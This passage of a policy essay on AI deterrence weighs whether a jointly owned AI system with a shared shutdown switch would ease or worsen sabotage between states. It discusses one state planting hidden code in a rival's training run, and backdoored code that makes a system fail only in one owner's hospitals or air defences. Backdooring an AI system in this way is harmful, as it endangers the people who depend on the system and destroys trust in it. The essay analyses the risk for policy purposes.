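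The switch would also answer an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, who call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a state threatening a rival's bid for total power is defending itself. The owners of a shared system would have accepted the switch in advance, so using it wouldn't be an attack. But that consent would also make misuse less risky for a blackmailer, who could claim to be exercising a right.

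Joint ownership reduces one weakness of MAIM. A state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide to sabotage it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that finding out is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. The owners of a shared system could all inspect it.

But people who can inspect a system can often tamper with it. Delaney mentions that China could plant hidden code in an American training run, or only claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models. Such a claim would be easier to believe about a shared system, because each owner's engineers would have helped to build it. A would also lose almost nothing by making the claim, whereas a halt would reduce its output by 2 percent.

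Sabotage would also suit a hostile owner because hidden code, unlike a halt under a single licence, could make the system fail only in B's hospitals or air defences. It could also leave B unsure whether the failure was an attack or a bug. Taking away A's switch wouldn't protect B from that. If B gave up its own switch as part of the bargain, it would have no agreed way to stop a system it suspected A had corrupted.
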